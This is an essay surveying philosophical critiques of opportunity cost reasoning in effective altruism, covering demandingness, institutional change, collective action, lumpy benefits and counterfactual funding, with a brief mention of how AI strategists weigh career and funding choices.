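# Critiques of opportunity cost reasoning in effective altruism and AI strategy

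## The opportunity cost argument and whether it demands too much

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up when money, time or attention goes to something else. Effective altruism (EA), a movement and set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible with given resources, applies this economic idea to ethics. On this view, a donor who gives to the local museum gives up the good that the same money would have done at the best charity they could have supported.

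Marginal value is the good done by one more unit, such as a dollar or a doctor, as opposed to the average good done by all units so far. Britain's doctors together save many lives, but an extra doctor adds little because those already working do most of the life-saving. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened if you hadn't.

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of EA's founders, applied these ideas to career choice in his book *Doing Good Better*. Amia Srinivasan retells his example in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of the book. A doctor in a poor country saves the equivalent of 300 lives over 40 years, but if she had turned the job down, someone else would probably have taken it and saved most of those people. A financier gives $50,000 a year over the same 40 years to the Against Malaria Foundation, which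 provides bed nets. At MacAskill's estimate of $3,400 a life, that $2 million saves about 588 people (Srinivasan has "around 580") who would otherwise have died. Even if we ignore the doctor's replacement, the financier saves more people as long as saving a life costs less than about $6,700. Counting the replacement makes the result much less sensitive to the cost estimate. If the replacement would have saved 270 of the 300, the doctor adds 30 lives, and the financier saves more people until the cost of saving a life reaches about $67,000.

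The reasoning rests on four premises:

1. The *comparison premise*: it is a mistake to choose an option that does less good than another one open to you.
2. The *measurement premise*: you can value the alternatives on one scale, such as lives saved.
3. The *counterfactual premise*: you can tell what would happen if you acted otherwise.
4. The *expected-value premise*: uncertain outcomes count by their value times their probability.

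AI strategists reason the same way. Someone choosing between a job at an AI company and one in government asks how much worse the next candidate would do in each. A funder compares a grant for one line of safety research with the best other use of the money. A developer or government deciding whether to delay advanced AI weighs the benefits lost during the delay against the risk the delay might remove.

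Each of the main objections challenges one premise. Critics who think EA gives institutions too little attention doubt the measurement premise. Arguments over replaceability raise doubts about the counterfactual premise, and calculations about vast future populations create problems for the expected-value premise. The objection that the argument demands too much applies to the comparison premise, and much depends on how strong a criticism "mistake" is meant to be.

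### Singer's pond and Srinivasan's dilemma

On the strongest reading of the opportunity cost argument, choosing the lesser option is morally wrong. This reading goes back to Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written while some nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medical care. Singer argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a death. He thought a weaker version, which asks us only to prevent *very* bad things when we sacrifice nothing morally significant, was enough for the Bengal case.

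Neither version makes an exception for distance or for the number of other people who could help. Singer considers a well-off person who reasons that she owes only £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone in her position gave that much. This would follow if the others were going to give, but they are not, so giving more than £5 would still prevent suffering.

Under Singer's argument, buying new clothes to look well dressed is wrong because the money could have kept someone from starving, and giving to famine relief is a duty rather than charity. Singer accepts that, as things stand, we ought to be "working full time" to relieve great suffering, though he allows that exhausted people help less. Some object that hardly anyone judges this way, and he answers that common opinion has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. Others worry that such a strict code would lead people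 to give up on morality altogether. He thinks this is unlikely because what people are willing to do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect.

EA's public message is less demanding. Giving What We Can, the charity MacAskill founded with the philosopher Toby Ord, encourages people to pledge at least 10 per cent of their income, and MacAskill allows a "cushy lifestyle" to those who donate a lot. Srinivasan thinks he has to choose between two versions of EA. If EA requires people to do the most good possible, it is as radical as Singer's view and would overturn most people's daily lives. If it asks only that they try to make things better, every decent person already agrees, and EA offers little new moral insight.

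Between these positions, a person can set aside a share of her resources and try to do the most good with that share. Gabriel, in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, describes a "thin" version of the doctrine along these lines, which many moral theories could accept, and contrasts it with a "thick" version that would have us maximise welfare at all times. Even the thin version makes a substantive claim. Rubenstein, in *The Lessons of Effective Altruism*, tells of Carol Sue Snowden, a librarian in Columbus, Ohio, who lived frugally and left her savings to the city's library and seven local schools. Most people would admire her, but by EA's standards she was right to give and gave to the wrong places. A defence of that judgement must explain why, if she was free to keep the money, she was not free to choose the library.

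### Optional to give, but not where

Theron Pummer gives the fullest answer in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016). He grants from the start that people need not make very large sacrifices. He imagines one runaway train heading for a stranger on track A and another heading for a hundred strangers on track B. You can stop either train by putting your arm in its way, but you cannot reach both tracks in time. Losing an arm is a large enough sacrifice that you may stand by, and you may also give your arm to save the hundred. But it seems wrong to give it to save the one instead. From this Pummer draws the principle that it is wrong to do something much worse than an alternative when the better act would require no greater sacrifice from you and all else is equal. He calls this principle Avoid Gratuitous Worseness.

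Charities can differ by as much as the two tracks do. In a commonly cited example, $40,000 trains one guide dog in the United States or pays for surgery that reverses the effects of trachoma, a blinding eye infection, for two thousand people in Africa. (Rubenstein, following MacAskill, puts the number at five hundred.) So a donor may keep her money or give it to the surgeons, but if the two gifts would cost her the same, she may not give it to the guide-dog charity. Pummer raised the matter with at least three hundred people, and about half found it plausible that a donor who is free not to give is instead free to give wherever she likes. This seems to weaken the second half of Srinivasan's dilemma, because it suggests that plenty of decent people reject a claim about doing good better.

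Joe Horton's 2017 paper "The All or Nothing Problem" raises a puzzle for the opportunity cost argument. Two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, save one child and lose both arms, or save both children and lose both arms. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one seems wrong because you could save the second child with no further sacrifice. Yet if one act is permissible and another is wrong, surely you ought to do the permissible one. It follows that a person who is not going to save both children ought to save neither. By the same reasoning, a donor who will pay for a guide dog but never for trachoma surgery ought to keep her money, which no sane ethics of giving should imply.

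Horton's solution appeals to what the person is willing to do. If you would give up your arms for one child, you can no longer cite your arms as a reason for not saving both. So you ought to save both, and failing that you ought to save one. Pummer replied in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) that this has two odd results. Nobody could go beyond duty in helping others, since anyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it and was therefore obliged to. The view also requires less of ungenerous people, because if two people both keep their arms, the one who was willing to lose them has acted wrongly while the one who was unwilling has not.

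Pummer would reject the inference that if one option is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to choose the permissible one. Suppose you can press one of two buttons, and pressing either will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals. The first saves a hundred children. The second saves the same hundred and also saves another child's foot. You may refuse to press either, and it would be wrong to press the first when you could press the second. But if you are not going to press the second, it would be absurd to say that you must let a hundred children die. You have a conditional permission to do the next best thing, or nothing, given that you won't do the best. For donors, this means that the less effective gift is still a mistake while the better one is available, but nobody should talk them out of it if they won't make the better one.

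The principle covers less ordinary giving than it first seems to, because it applies only where the better act costs the giver no more. Pummer counts as a cost any loss to the giver's projects, personal concerns or relationships, as well as to her well-being. Someone devoted to fighting blindness therefore bears an extra cost when she gives to a malaria charity instead, and the principle does not apply to her choice. Pummer does extend it to cases where the extra cost is small. If you would lose your arm by saving either the one or the hundred, and saving the hundred would also give you a mild sore throat, it would still be wrong to save the one. But he admits that the principle becomes less plausible the larger the extra cost it ignores. For donors with strong attachments, it may only guide the choice among charities within the cause they already care about.

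Berkey (2020), in *Effectiveness and Demandingness*, argues that these conditional obligations hold in only a quite narrow range of charitable cases. Effective altruists who want to keep their central claims about giving must therefore accept that well-off people have unconditional obligations that are at least fairly demanding. If that is right, Srinivasan's dilemma again has some force. Effective altruists who say that Snowden should have passed over the library where she had worked for thirty years need a claim about what she owed to strangers in the first place.

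### Who bears the cost

The demandingness objection holds that a moral view is wrong if it requires too great a sacrifice. It is usually aimed at consequentialism, on which an act is wrong if some alternative would have had a better outcome. David Sobel's 2007 paper *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* examines what the objection assumes. In his example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one, while Sally will die without one of his. Consequentialism requires Joe to give her a kidney, and the objector protests that this asks too much of him. But Sally could complain too, because a morality that lets Joe keep his kidney leaves her to bear a larger loss than the one it spares him. Her life is the opportunity cost of Joe keeping his second kidney, and the objection does not count that cost as a demand on anyone.

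Sobel argues that anyone who leaves out the costs to people who go unhelped must already believe that costs a morality *requires* people to bear matter more than equal costs it *allows* others to bear. Anyone who believes this has already rejected consequentialism, so the complaint that it demands too much cannot be their reason for rejecting it. Counting a lifetime of sacrifices instead of a single kidney donation does not help, because the count still omits the costs to those who go unhelped.

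He builds on Shelly Kagan, who showed that the objection cannot rest on the size of the sacrifice. Samuel Scheffler proposed letting people give extra weight to their own interests. If Joe may count his interests a hundred times over, he may refuse to give up his kidney, but he may also harm others for his own gain, which no one who presses the demandingness objection wants to allow. Ordinary morality can also be very demanding, since it forbids Sally to take the kidney by force even though she will die without it.

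Richard Yetter Chappell endorses this argument in a blog post, *Is Consequentialism More Demanding?* (2016), and adds that the so-called moderate views place extremely heavy burdens on the worst-off. The essay *Care and demandingness* addresses the demandingness objection differently. It argues that in empirical matters, and in matters of a person's own interest, it makes little sense to treat the burden a claim would impose as evidence against it, just as a patient has no reason to doubt a diagnosis because the treatment is gruelling.

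Sobel's argument does not show that Joe must give up the kidney. There may be good independent grounds for treating required and permitted costs differently, perhaps in the difference between doing harm and allowing it, or in people's authority over their own bodies. Sobel claims only that the case against consequentialism has to rest on such grounds. He stands by this in a later paper, *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, and asks objectors to explain which costs count as especially demanding. The same question applies to attempts to make Singer's principle less demanding. In *Risky Giving*, Pummer suggests that a large cost to the giver can be about as morally significant as preventing something very bad, so a principle like Singer's need not require giving until one is poor. However, he makes this suggestion having already accepted that people may decline to do what is best.

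Reading "mistake" more weakly also makes the argument less accusatory. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, holds that a generous choice can go beyond duty without being the best available. Someone who picks the worse option has made a practical mistake, but in general others shouldn't blame her for it. On this view, EA is one project in a well-rounded life, though it is always better to do better. Spencer Case, in *Rethinking Demandingness*, denies that this kind of retreat helps, arguing that scalar consequentialism, which ranks acts as better or worse without drawing a line where duty begins, is no less demanding than maximising consequentialism. Chappell's version does at least remove the accusation, but it also gives up the claim that Snowden wronged anybody, which some effective altruists will want to keep.

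### Whether it demands the wrong things

Srinivasan is less worried that this reasoning demands too much than that it demands the wrong things, because it sets aside the attachments and loyalties that make up a human life. Suppose you can spend a few hours either consoling a bereaved friend or earning money for an effective charity. A utilitarian would tell you to work. A moderate effective altruist would let you stay with your friend, provided you do enough good elsewhere. Srinivasan thinks both misunderstand the situation equally badly. In her view, you should stay because it is your friend who is in distress, regardless of how much good you have done elsewhere.

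Srinivasan finds the same error in a story MacAskill tells about himself. He had visited a hospital in Addis Ababa that treats women with fistula, a debilitating condition, and had hugged patients who thanked him for coming. Later he decided not to donate to the Fistula Foundation, the hospital's main charitable backer, because he believed he could help people more elsewhere. He reasoned that it was arbitrary that he had seen this problem first-hand and not another, and that favouring these women would be unfair to those he could have helped more. Srinivasan answers that which friends and family we have is just as arbitrary. She suggests that once a chance meeting has become part of someone's life, it may no longer be arbitrary in any sense that matters to ethics.

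The two cases can be judged separately. Few impartialists need to deny the claims of the bereaved friend. Chappell thinks an effective altruist can at least choose to meet her special obligations first, as parents do with their children, and apply EA's principles to what is left. He also says he sees much appeal in the utilitarian view that helping more is always morally better. Philosophers need not treat friendship as a burden on the giver, either. Pummer allows that a friend's death at the hands of a drunk driver might in itself give someone a reason to campaign against drunk driving, whatever its effect on her own projects. On these views, the comparison premise applies only to a person's general efforts to help strangers. This is a real retreat from Singer's position, and Srinivasan's criticism justifies it.

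Her argument has more difficulty with the fistula hospital, because it needs a hug and a word of thanks to create the sort of claim that years of friendship create. She puts this tentatively, as something "we might even think". Rubenstein notes that EA already has a place for gifts that express a bond, such as sponsoring a niece's charity dance. They count as personal spending, and nobody need object so long as they do not displace the donations meant to do the most good. EA resists letting a single gift serve both purposes, because the loss can be so large. She asks what a donor would say to a young adult going blind from trachoma who wanted to know why the money had paid for one five-hundredth of a guide dog.

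Srinivasan also asks whether it isn't just as unfair that the women MacAskill met have a condition too expensive to be "worth" funding. Chappell answers a similar complaint from the head of Oxfam GB, who said that sending aid only where schooling is cheap would abandon the children of South Sudan. If the same money could educate 100 children there or 1,000 in Bangladesh, some children will go without either way, but choosing South Sudan leaves out 900 more. Chappell thinks individuals are what ultimately matter, and that the Bangladeshi children's claim is no weaker just because the donor has never thought of them as a group. The reply is persuasive partly because a school place is the same kind of good in both countries, whereas ranking bed nets above fistula surgery requires MacAskill to weigh preventing a death against curing a disability.

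## Alternatives that are hard to measure, and institutional change

Health economists compare preventing a death with curing a disability by counting quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and MacAskill uses the unit as a rough measure of good. On the scale that Srinivasan reports, a year of blindness counts as 0.4, so curing a blind 20-year-old who lives to 70 yields 30 QALYs, while giving antiretroviral drugs to a 40-year-old with AIDS yields 6.5. The weights are open to doubt, since dialysis patients rate their lives at 0.56 but people who don't need dialysis predict 0.39. Outsiders may overestimate how bad dialysis is, or patients may forget how good life was before. A donor can still work with such numbers, but Srinivasan's larger complaint against the measurement premise concerns alternatives for which nobody has numbers.

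MacAskill helped an Oxford student of philosophy, politics and economics decide whether to go into politics. He estimated that, historically, one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become an MP. Using a conservative estimate of the resources an average MP controls, he valued her run for Parliament at £8 million, which was enough to justify it over her other options. Srinivasan doubts that someone with less conventional ambitions would get the same approval. To value a career as an anti-capitalist revolutionary, MacAskill would need to put a value on an unrecognisably different world and estimate the probability of bringing it about. She thinks the calculation becomes less useful as the figures become less certain, and effective altruists then fall back on common sense like everyone else.

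She also objects to their assumption that everyone else will carry on with business as usual, which they make to work out what one more person can add. This assumption treats international finance, debt, war and the exploitation of labour, all of which she counts among the deep sources of global misery, as mere background to an individual's choices.

Srinivasan concedes that nothing in EA's principles requires this. An effective altruist who concluded that revolution would do the most good should support it. They could even take a paid job to fund it, as Engels did when he worked at a Manchester mill to support Marx's writing of *Capital*. MacAskill himself allows that justice, dignity and self-determination could count as goods alongside health.

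### Whether the critique conflicts with EA's principles

Jeff McMahan (2016), in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, accepts Srinivasan's description but denies that it describes a fault. "I am neither a community nor a state," he writes, and he can decide only what he himself will do, given what others will in fact do. He could work to reform his state's institutions, but that might give him a much lower chance of making a difference to badly off people. He thinks it is better if some people give direct aid while others work for reform. He compares calling direct aid self-indulgent to condemning a doctor for treating the victims of a war instead of eliminating the causes of war.

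The comparison works well as a defence of the doctor, but it is less useful to a student who is still choosing between medicine and peace negotiation. Under the comparison premise, she has to ask which would do more good. She can't answer that just from the fact that the world needs both, because she also has to know which field has more need of one additional person.

McMahan takes another group of critics more seriously and finds their criticisms "quite forceful". Development economists such as Angus Deaton argue that when foreign charities provide what a government should, a dictator can spend his own revenue on weapons and soldiers. Aid may also keep popular discontent low enough for him to stay in power. If these critics are right about a particular country, the estimated cost of saving a life there omits a political harm that may be as hard to measure as the benefits of reform.

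The most systematic defence is Berkey's *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2017), which argues that no version of the critique is both plausible and inconsistent with EA's core commitments. If a person's efforts would help to bring about a good reform, the effects are so large that this may well be the most good she can do, in which case she should do it by EA's own standards. If her efforts wouldn't help, because too few others will join in, it seems unreasonable to say that she should spend her money on a futile campaign while people with urgent needs go without. Berkey adds that, depending on the evidence, effective altruists should perhaps all be devoting most of their time and resources to institutional reform.

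Berkey also points out that effective altruists already fund work against existential risks (human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) even though any one project is unlikely to succeed, so they should be open to political reforms that are unlikely to succeed too. But critics who favour such reforms tend to think work on existential risk is misguided, and Berkey sees no principled basis for ranking reform above both that work and bed nets. He adds that critics cannot say respect for today's poor requires reform, because reform takes so long that many of the people it helps will be different people.

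Berkey's argument seems right about principles, and Srinivasan had largely conceded the point. But his argument assumes that effective altruists would recognise a promising reform, and whether they would depends on their methods.

### Doing the most good together

Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, still finds a gap in effective altruism's principles. Suppose you and I are the only donors, and each of us can give either to GiveDirectly, which transfers cash to very poor people, or to a group lobbying to remove immigration restrictions. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. A single gift to the lobbyists achieves nothing, but if we both fund them, the restrictions are lifted and millions of people escape poverty.

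Suppose you and I both give to GiveDirectly. Given what you are doing, I do the most good I can, because switching alone would waste my gift, and the same is true of you. We have both done what EA asks, yet millions of people we could have helped by switching together remain poor.

Dietz calls EA's instruction to individuals incomplete, but he does not conclude that it is wrong. The instruction allows either result, because if we both fund the lobbyists, each of us also does the most good we can, given the other's choice. He would therefore add an obligation that we hold as a group. To act on it, donors could use "team reasoning", in which each asks what the group should do and then does her part if she expects the others to do theirs.

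Berkey (2019), in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, replies that Dietz's objection differs from the one other critics were making. Those critics seem to think EA is wrong about what individuals should do, which Dietz denies. Berkey also argues that EA isn't objectionably incomplete, because it is a social movement. Other theories can explain why its members should be ready to cooperate and pool their money, without supposing that groups have obligations of their own.

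In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi gives a more practical reply, that the two donors could talk to each other. An individual can propose a joint gift, and one who wants to do the most good already has reason to propose it if it is likely to lead to a much better outcome. Effective altruists already hold conferences and argue online all the time.

Broi also doubts that real campaigns resemble the example. Dietz had suggested that members of Giving What We Can, who had by then donated about $25 million, might have done more good by opposing Brexit or Donald Trump in 2016. He admitted, though, that Hillary Clinton lost despite outspending Trump by about $370 million. Nobody giving to Clinton's campaign could know that one gift would do nothing and several would win the election. A donor would more reasonably expect one gift to raise her chances slightly and ten gifts to raise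 them by up to ten times as much. Dietz's donors fail because they don't coordinate, but they know exactly what coordination would achieve, which real donors to political causes seldom know.

### Diminishing returns

Broi therefore redirects the critique at EA's methods. He suspects that effective altruists might not find an effective reform even if one were available, because they usually assume diminishing returns. On this assumption, each extra dollar spent on a problem does less good than the one before, since earlier donors have taken the best opportunities. MacAskill treats this as a rule of thumb for comparing causes, and it is why effective altruists look for neglected problems. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an EA researcher, compared the search to prospecting for gold, where the first people to arrive find nuggets on the ground. Broi replies that there may also be a large seam deep underground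 that only a big team can reach.

He gives a version of the two-donor game with diminishing returns. A safe project produces 0.6 units of good if one donor supports it and 1 if both do. A reform produces nothing with one donor and 2 units with both. If the money is allocated one donor at a time, the first donor's money does the most good in the safe project, where it adds 0.6 units. The second donor's money also does the most good there, because it adds 0.4 units and would add nothing to the reform. Each step is the best available, but the total is 1 unit, half of what the donors could have achieved. To do better, they would have to consider their combined budget from the start or save until they could afford the reform.

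Taking the easy gains first could also make reform harder later. If a charity provides a service that the state should provide, the poor people most likely to lobby the state may turn to the charity instead. Broi leaves open whether any reform with increasing returns would do more good than EA's usual recommendations. He also leaves open how much the assumption of diminishing returns shapes what effective altruists do.

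### Benefits that come in lumps

*Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) examines how charity evaluators estimate the value of the next dollar. The evaluators divide a programme's past benefits by its costs or, with better data, divide the latest change in benefits by the latest change in costs. They then predict that the next dollar will achieve about as much, as long as the charity has room for more funding. Côté and Steuwer call this "myopic marginalism". It works when benefits are continuous, so that a small increase in spending produces a small increase in good, as when one more bed net does roughly as much as the last. But it fails when a benefit is lumpy and arrives all at once after a threshold.

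One illustration is a farmer, Mnemosyne, who needs to shift a lump of hardened magma that is too heavy for one person. She can move it only when her wife, Scathach, joins in. Measured at the margin, Scathach's contribution is the whole result and Mnemosyne's is zero, though the job needed both. If Mnemosyne had a field full of lumps and judged by the output of the first worker, she would never hire anyone.

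The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides the credit more sensibly. It gives each party their average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. If Mnemosyne arrives first, she adds nothing and Scathach adds one moved lump. If Scathach arrives first, their contributions swap, so each averages half a lump.

Côté and Steuwer think many oppressive customs have the same structure. Their main example is infibulation, the most severe form of female genital mutilation. In communities that practise it, men refuse to marry women who have not undergone it, and women have few prospects outside marriage. In a two-woman model, each gets a payoff of 4 if both refuse and −1 if both conform, while a woman who refuses alone gets −3. When everyone else conforms, conforming is the better choice, though all would gain if everyone stopped. As more families refuse, the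 penalty for refusing shrinks, until at some point everyone else follows. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up.

A charity that persuades families one at a time may therefore produce no benefit for years, and may even leave early refusers worse off, until one more family's refusal brings about the whole benefit. Anyone who applied myopic marginalism before that point would rank the charity near the bottom, however much good it was about to do.

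To compute a Shapley value here, an evaluator would need to know what groups of every size could achieve. Mnemosyne knew that her lump took two people. Engineers know roughly what a water treatment plant will cost before it cleans any water, so evaluators can handle that lump too. But the tipping point of a custom could be anywhere from one family to all of them. Past cases are of little help in estimating it. Only China practised footbinding, and it's unclear whether we can learn much about infibulation from how footbinding ended, or whether evidence from Eritrea would apply in Afghanistan.

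Even when a benefit arrives all at once, its expected value can grow smoothly as more people act. Suppose that 100 households follow a harmful custom, which will collapse once enough of them refuse, and that the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100. The first household to refuse is decisive if the threshold is 1, the thirty-seventh if it is 37, and so on, so each has a 1 in 100 chance of being decisive. If ending the custom is worth $1 million, persuading one household is worth $10,000 in expectation (ignoring the harm to early refusers). The Shapley value gives the same answer, because the households are interchangeable and each gets a hundredth of the credit wherever the threshold lies.

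Now suppose that 40 households have refused and the custom survives. The threshold must be one of the remaining 60 numbers, so the next refusal has a 1 in 60 chance of being decisive and is worth about $16,700. Under myopic marginalism, its value would be zero. The chance that the next refusal will be decisive has risen with each refusal, even though none has ended the custom.

So expected value can account for thresholds if the probabilities are known, but they rarely are. Suppose another forecaster thinks the threshold is between 81 and 100. A charity that can afford to persuade 50 households has an even chance of success by the first estimate and none by the second. Forty refusals without a collapse would do little to settle the dispute, since the first forecaster gave that result a 60 per cent chance and the second was certain of it. Broi points out that even with a threshold, expected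 returns diminish if each further effort is less likely than the last to trigger the change.

### Choosing what is proven

Someone might answer that donors should choose proven programmes, because most well-meant ones disappoint. According to one American research group, up to 75 per cent of the social programmes tested had no measurable benefit. Money given to an unproven campaign against child marriage can't also buy bed nets, which are known to save lives.

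Côté and Steuwer reply that a test cannot be used to rank two kinds of benefit if it reliably detects one and usually misses the other. If evaluators would have given the campaign a low score even if it were excellent, donors can learn very little from its low score.

A more careful version of the defence appeals to caution. The charity evaluator GiveWell has said it generally prefers strong evidence that a donation will do a lot of good to weak evidence that it will do far more. Decision theorists call this ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Côté and Steuwer accept that it is reasonable, but they think a donor can also rationally be indifferent to ambiguity. An effective altruist who tells other donors they are mistaken needs to show that those donors are *required* to be cautious in this way.

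They add that caution looks less attractive when many donors exercise it repeatedly. Preferring known odds makes sense when both lotteries pay cash, but the charitable options with good evidence nearly always provide health or income, so cautious donors would neglect liberty and justice every time. Caution can also mean avoiding harm, and direct aid carries some risk of weakening the state, as McMahan's economists warned. Côté and Steuwer think that campaigns against oppressive customs mostly avoid this risk, because governments either have no interest in such work or need help with it. But in their own model these campaigns can also do harm, because one that stalls before the tipping point leaves the families who refused the custom worse off.

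They conclude that donors may choose either GiveWell's charities or a group such as Girls Not Brides, which campaigns against child marriage. This is a real but limited concession to ordinary views of giving, because effective altruists can still criticise gifts to rich universities or the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which offer neither well-measured aid nor a chance of ending an oppressive practice. Donors can also check whether a campaign shows signs of promise, such as meeting its own goals. Laboratory work by James Andreoni and colleagues suggests that a norm can be made to collapse faster by publicising polls that show people want change, or by rewarding the first people who refuse to follow it.

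### What a large EA funder does now

Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder associated with EA, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It directed over $1 billion that year, and some of its money goes to changing policy. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says it was the earliest major funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for looser zoning rules so that developers can build more homes. In the early and mid-2010s, many academics blamed zoning for high housing costs, but there were almost no organisers or advocates. A few small grants made the funder the movement's biggest backer. Its grantees have since led campaigns for New York's City of Yes plan and California's SB 79, which Coefficient Giving expects to enable hundreds of thousands of new homes.

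It has also set up two funds for economic growth, the $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund and the Global Growth Fund. Justin Sandefur, formerly of the think tank Center for Global Development, leads the second. Direct aid remains a large part of its work, and it credits its global health grants with saving more than 100,000 lives.

The chief executive, Alexander Berger, describes the funder's traditional approach as "marginalist". It tries to make the last dollar do about as much good in every fund, and moves money to funds that offer better returns. As budgets grow, he wants staff to focus less on these trade-offs and more on ambitious goals. Many of the best grants were far above the funder's usual bar, but became available only after its staff had recruited a founder or helped to create an organisation, so comparing existing applications would not have found them. This point is close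 to Broi's criticism, and it comes from inside the movement. Berger still sees an advantage in marginalism, because a funder who backs any good enough proposal is less likely to treat grantees as subcontractors for its own strategy.

This record answers the charge that effective altruists ignore institutions, at least for Coefficient Giving. The zoning grants also show that a funder can back political change before it has past returns to measure. We can't tell from the letter whether such grants do more good than bed nets, because it presents the organisation's biggest wins and omits how many of its political bets failed. Srinivasan would probably say that zoning reform is closer to the student's run for Parliament than to the revolutionary's career, since economists can estimate what a new home is worth and the reform leaves most of the institutions she worries about in place. Berger's staff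 have to rely heavily on their own judgement when they choose which movements to build, as Srinivasan said effective altruists would once they took on political problems.

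## Working out what would have happened anyway

Coefficient Giving's early grants to housing campaigners probably changed a lot, because almost nobody else was paying for that work. But several large funders pay for bed nets, so a donor who buys some has to ask whether someone else would have bought them.

Budolfson and Spears (2019), in *The hidden zero problem*, split the good that a donated dollar does into three factors:

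good per dollar donated = good per unit of activity × activity per dollar of budget × change in budget per dollar donated

A recent grant supplies figures for the first two. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026) and GiveWell gave $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The money will buy about 90 million nets, which GiveWell expects to avert roughly 67,000 deaths. Each net therefore averts about 0.00074 deaths and each dollar buys about a third of a net, which works out at one death averted for every $4,100 or so. (These are averages over the whole grant, standing in for marginal figures.)

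The third factor depends on other funders. If the charity would have had the same budget without your gift, the factor is zero and so is the product, however well the nets work. Budolfson and Spears call this a hidden zero, because a charity can top the rankings on the other factors while a donation to it achieves nothing. They add that a donation could do harm.

Coefficient Giving says that without its grant, 10 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no funding for their 2027–2029 net campaigns. If other funders would have paid for nets in some of the remaining 16, those nets would have saved some of the 67,000 people anyway, and part of the grant's effect depends on how those funders use that money now.

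### When a larger funder would have paid

Money is fungible, meaning that one funder's gift frees another's money for other uses. Suppose you give $10,000 to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000, and there was an 80 per cent chance that a large foundation would have given the money if you hadn't. Your gift seems to save two people. But if the foundation would have given, your gift leaves it with an extra $10,000, and your impact is whatever it does with that money.

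If the foundation spends the freed money on something three-quarters as good, that money saves 1.5 lives, and the expected value of your gift is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.6 lives. If the foundation never spends it, the expected value is only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 lives. If your $10,000 would save one life at a charity that no foundation would support, giving there is worse than a gift worth 1.6 lives but better than one worth 0.4. The ranking therefore depends on a guess about what the foundation does with the freed money. The two gifts tie if that money does 37.5 per cent as much good as yours.

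The three-factor product is 0.4 either way, because the charity's budget rises by an average of only 20 cents for each dollar you donate. The product leaves out the other 1.2 lives, which are saved at other charities, unless "good" includes what other funders do with the money your donation frees.

In 2016, a guest article published by the IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, argued for the more pessimistic guess. It said that the top charities could use only a limited amount of money, and that large donors using similar evidence had far more than those charities needed. One of these donors was Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's spending. Because proven, high-impact projects were rare, the large donors might never spend the money that small donors saved them.

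GiveWell and Good Ventures had already tried to fix the problem by "splitting". They would announce what share of the charities' needs they planned to meet and give no more, even if that left a shortfall. The article's objection was that other large donors might still step in. If they didn't, students would have to pay for life-saving aid that billionaires had declined to fund. That may well be unfair, but it would make a student's gift more effective, since nobody else would pay for the aid.

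The claim about limited room for more funding has not held up well. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and more than $400 million in the first half of 2026. But small donors now give alongside a much bigger backup funder.

### A billion dollars for GiveWell's recommendations

On July 23, 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell-recommended programmes from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) calls the increase a one-off surge and attributes it mainly to the prospect of more philanthropic money in later years. If future donors will fund the cheapest ways of saving lives, it makes sense to spend more now, while such opportunities still go unfunded, and to help charities grow enough to use the later money.

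This is a counterfactual guess about donors who haven't given yet. In September, Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) split the forecast into three uncertain numbers: the value of some very volatile assets, the share of them that will soon go to philanthropy, and the share of that giving that will go to global health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving thinks the total is as likely to be far above its expectations as to be low or zero.

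GiveWell and Coefficient Giving have both lowered their bars for what to fund. GiveWell sets its bar at the level where it expects to fund everything above it, so the bar falls as expected donations rise. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell lowered its bar earlier that year from 8 to 6 times its benchmark, which may allow about $90 million in extra grants. Coefficient Giving cut its bar from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At 1,000x, a grant has to do as much good per dollar as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or add a year of healthy life for every $100.

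Donors disagreed about whether to give elsewhere. The new commitment is about as large as the total GiveWell expected to grant in 2026, so some argued that other donors should support smaller organisations for now and return if GiveWell needed them later. Others answered that GiveWell finds more to fund when it expects more money. GiveWell says that needs still far exceed what it expects to raise, and promises to tell donors if it comes to think there are more effective options. Coefficient Giving concedes that an extra dollar to GiveWell does less good now than in the past couple of years. It calls some movement away from GiveWell "perfectly rational" but warns donors against overreacting.

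The two funders' thresholds give a rough idea of how much displacement matters. Coefficient Giving estimates that its 1,000x threshold is equivalent to about 4.5x on GiveWell's scale. An extra dollar to GiveWell should pay for something near 6x. If it only replaces a dollar from Coefficient Giving, which then spends that dollar at its own threshold, the result is 4.5x, or three-quarters as much. A donor who knows of something better than 6x should therefore switch to it, and a donor whose best alternative is below 4.5x should stay with GiveWell. The chance of displacement matters only if the best alternative is between 4.5x and 6x. At 5x, for example, GiveWell is the better choice unless that chance is above two-thirds.

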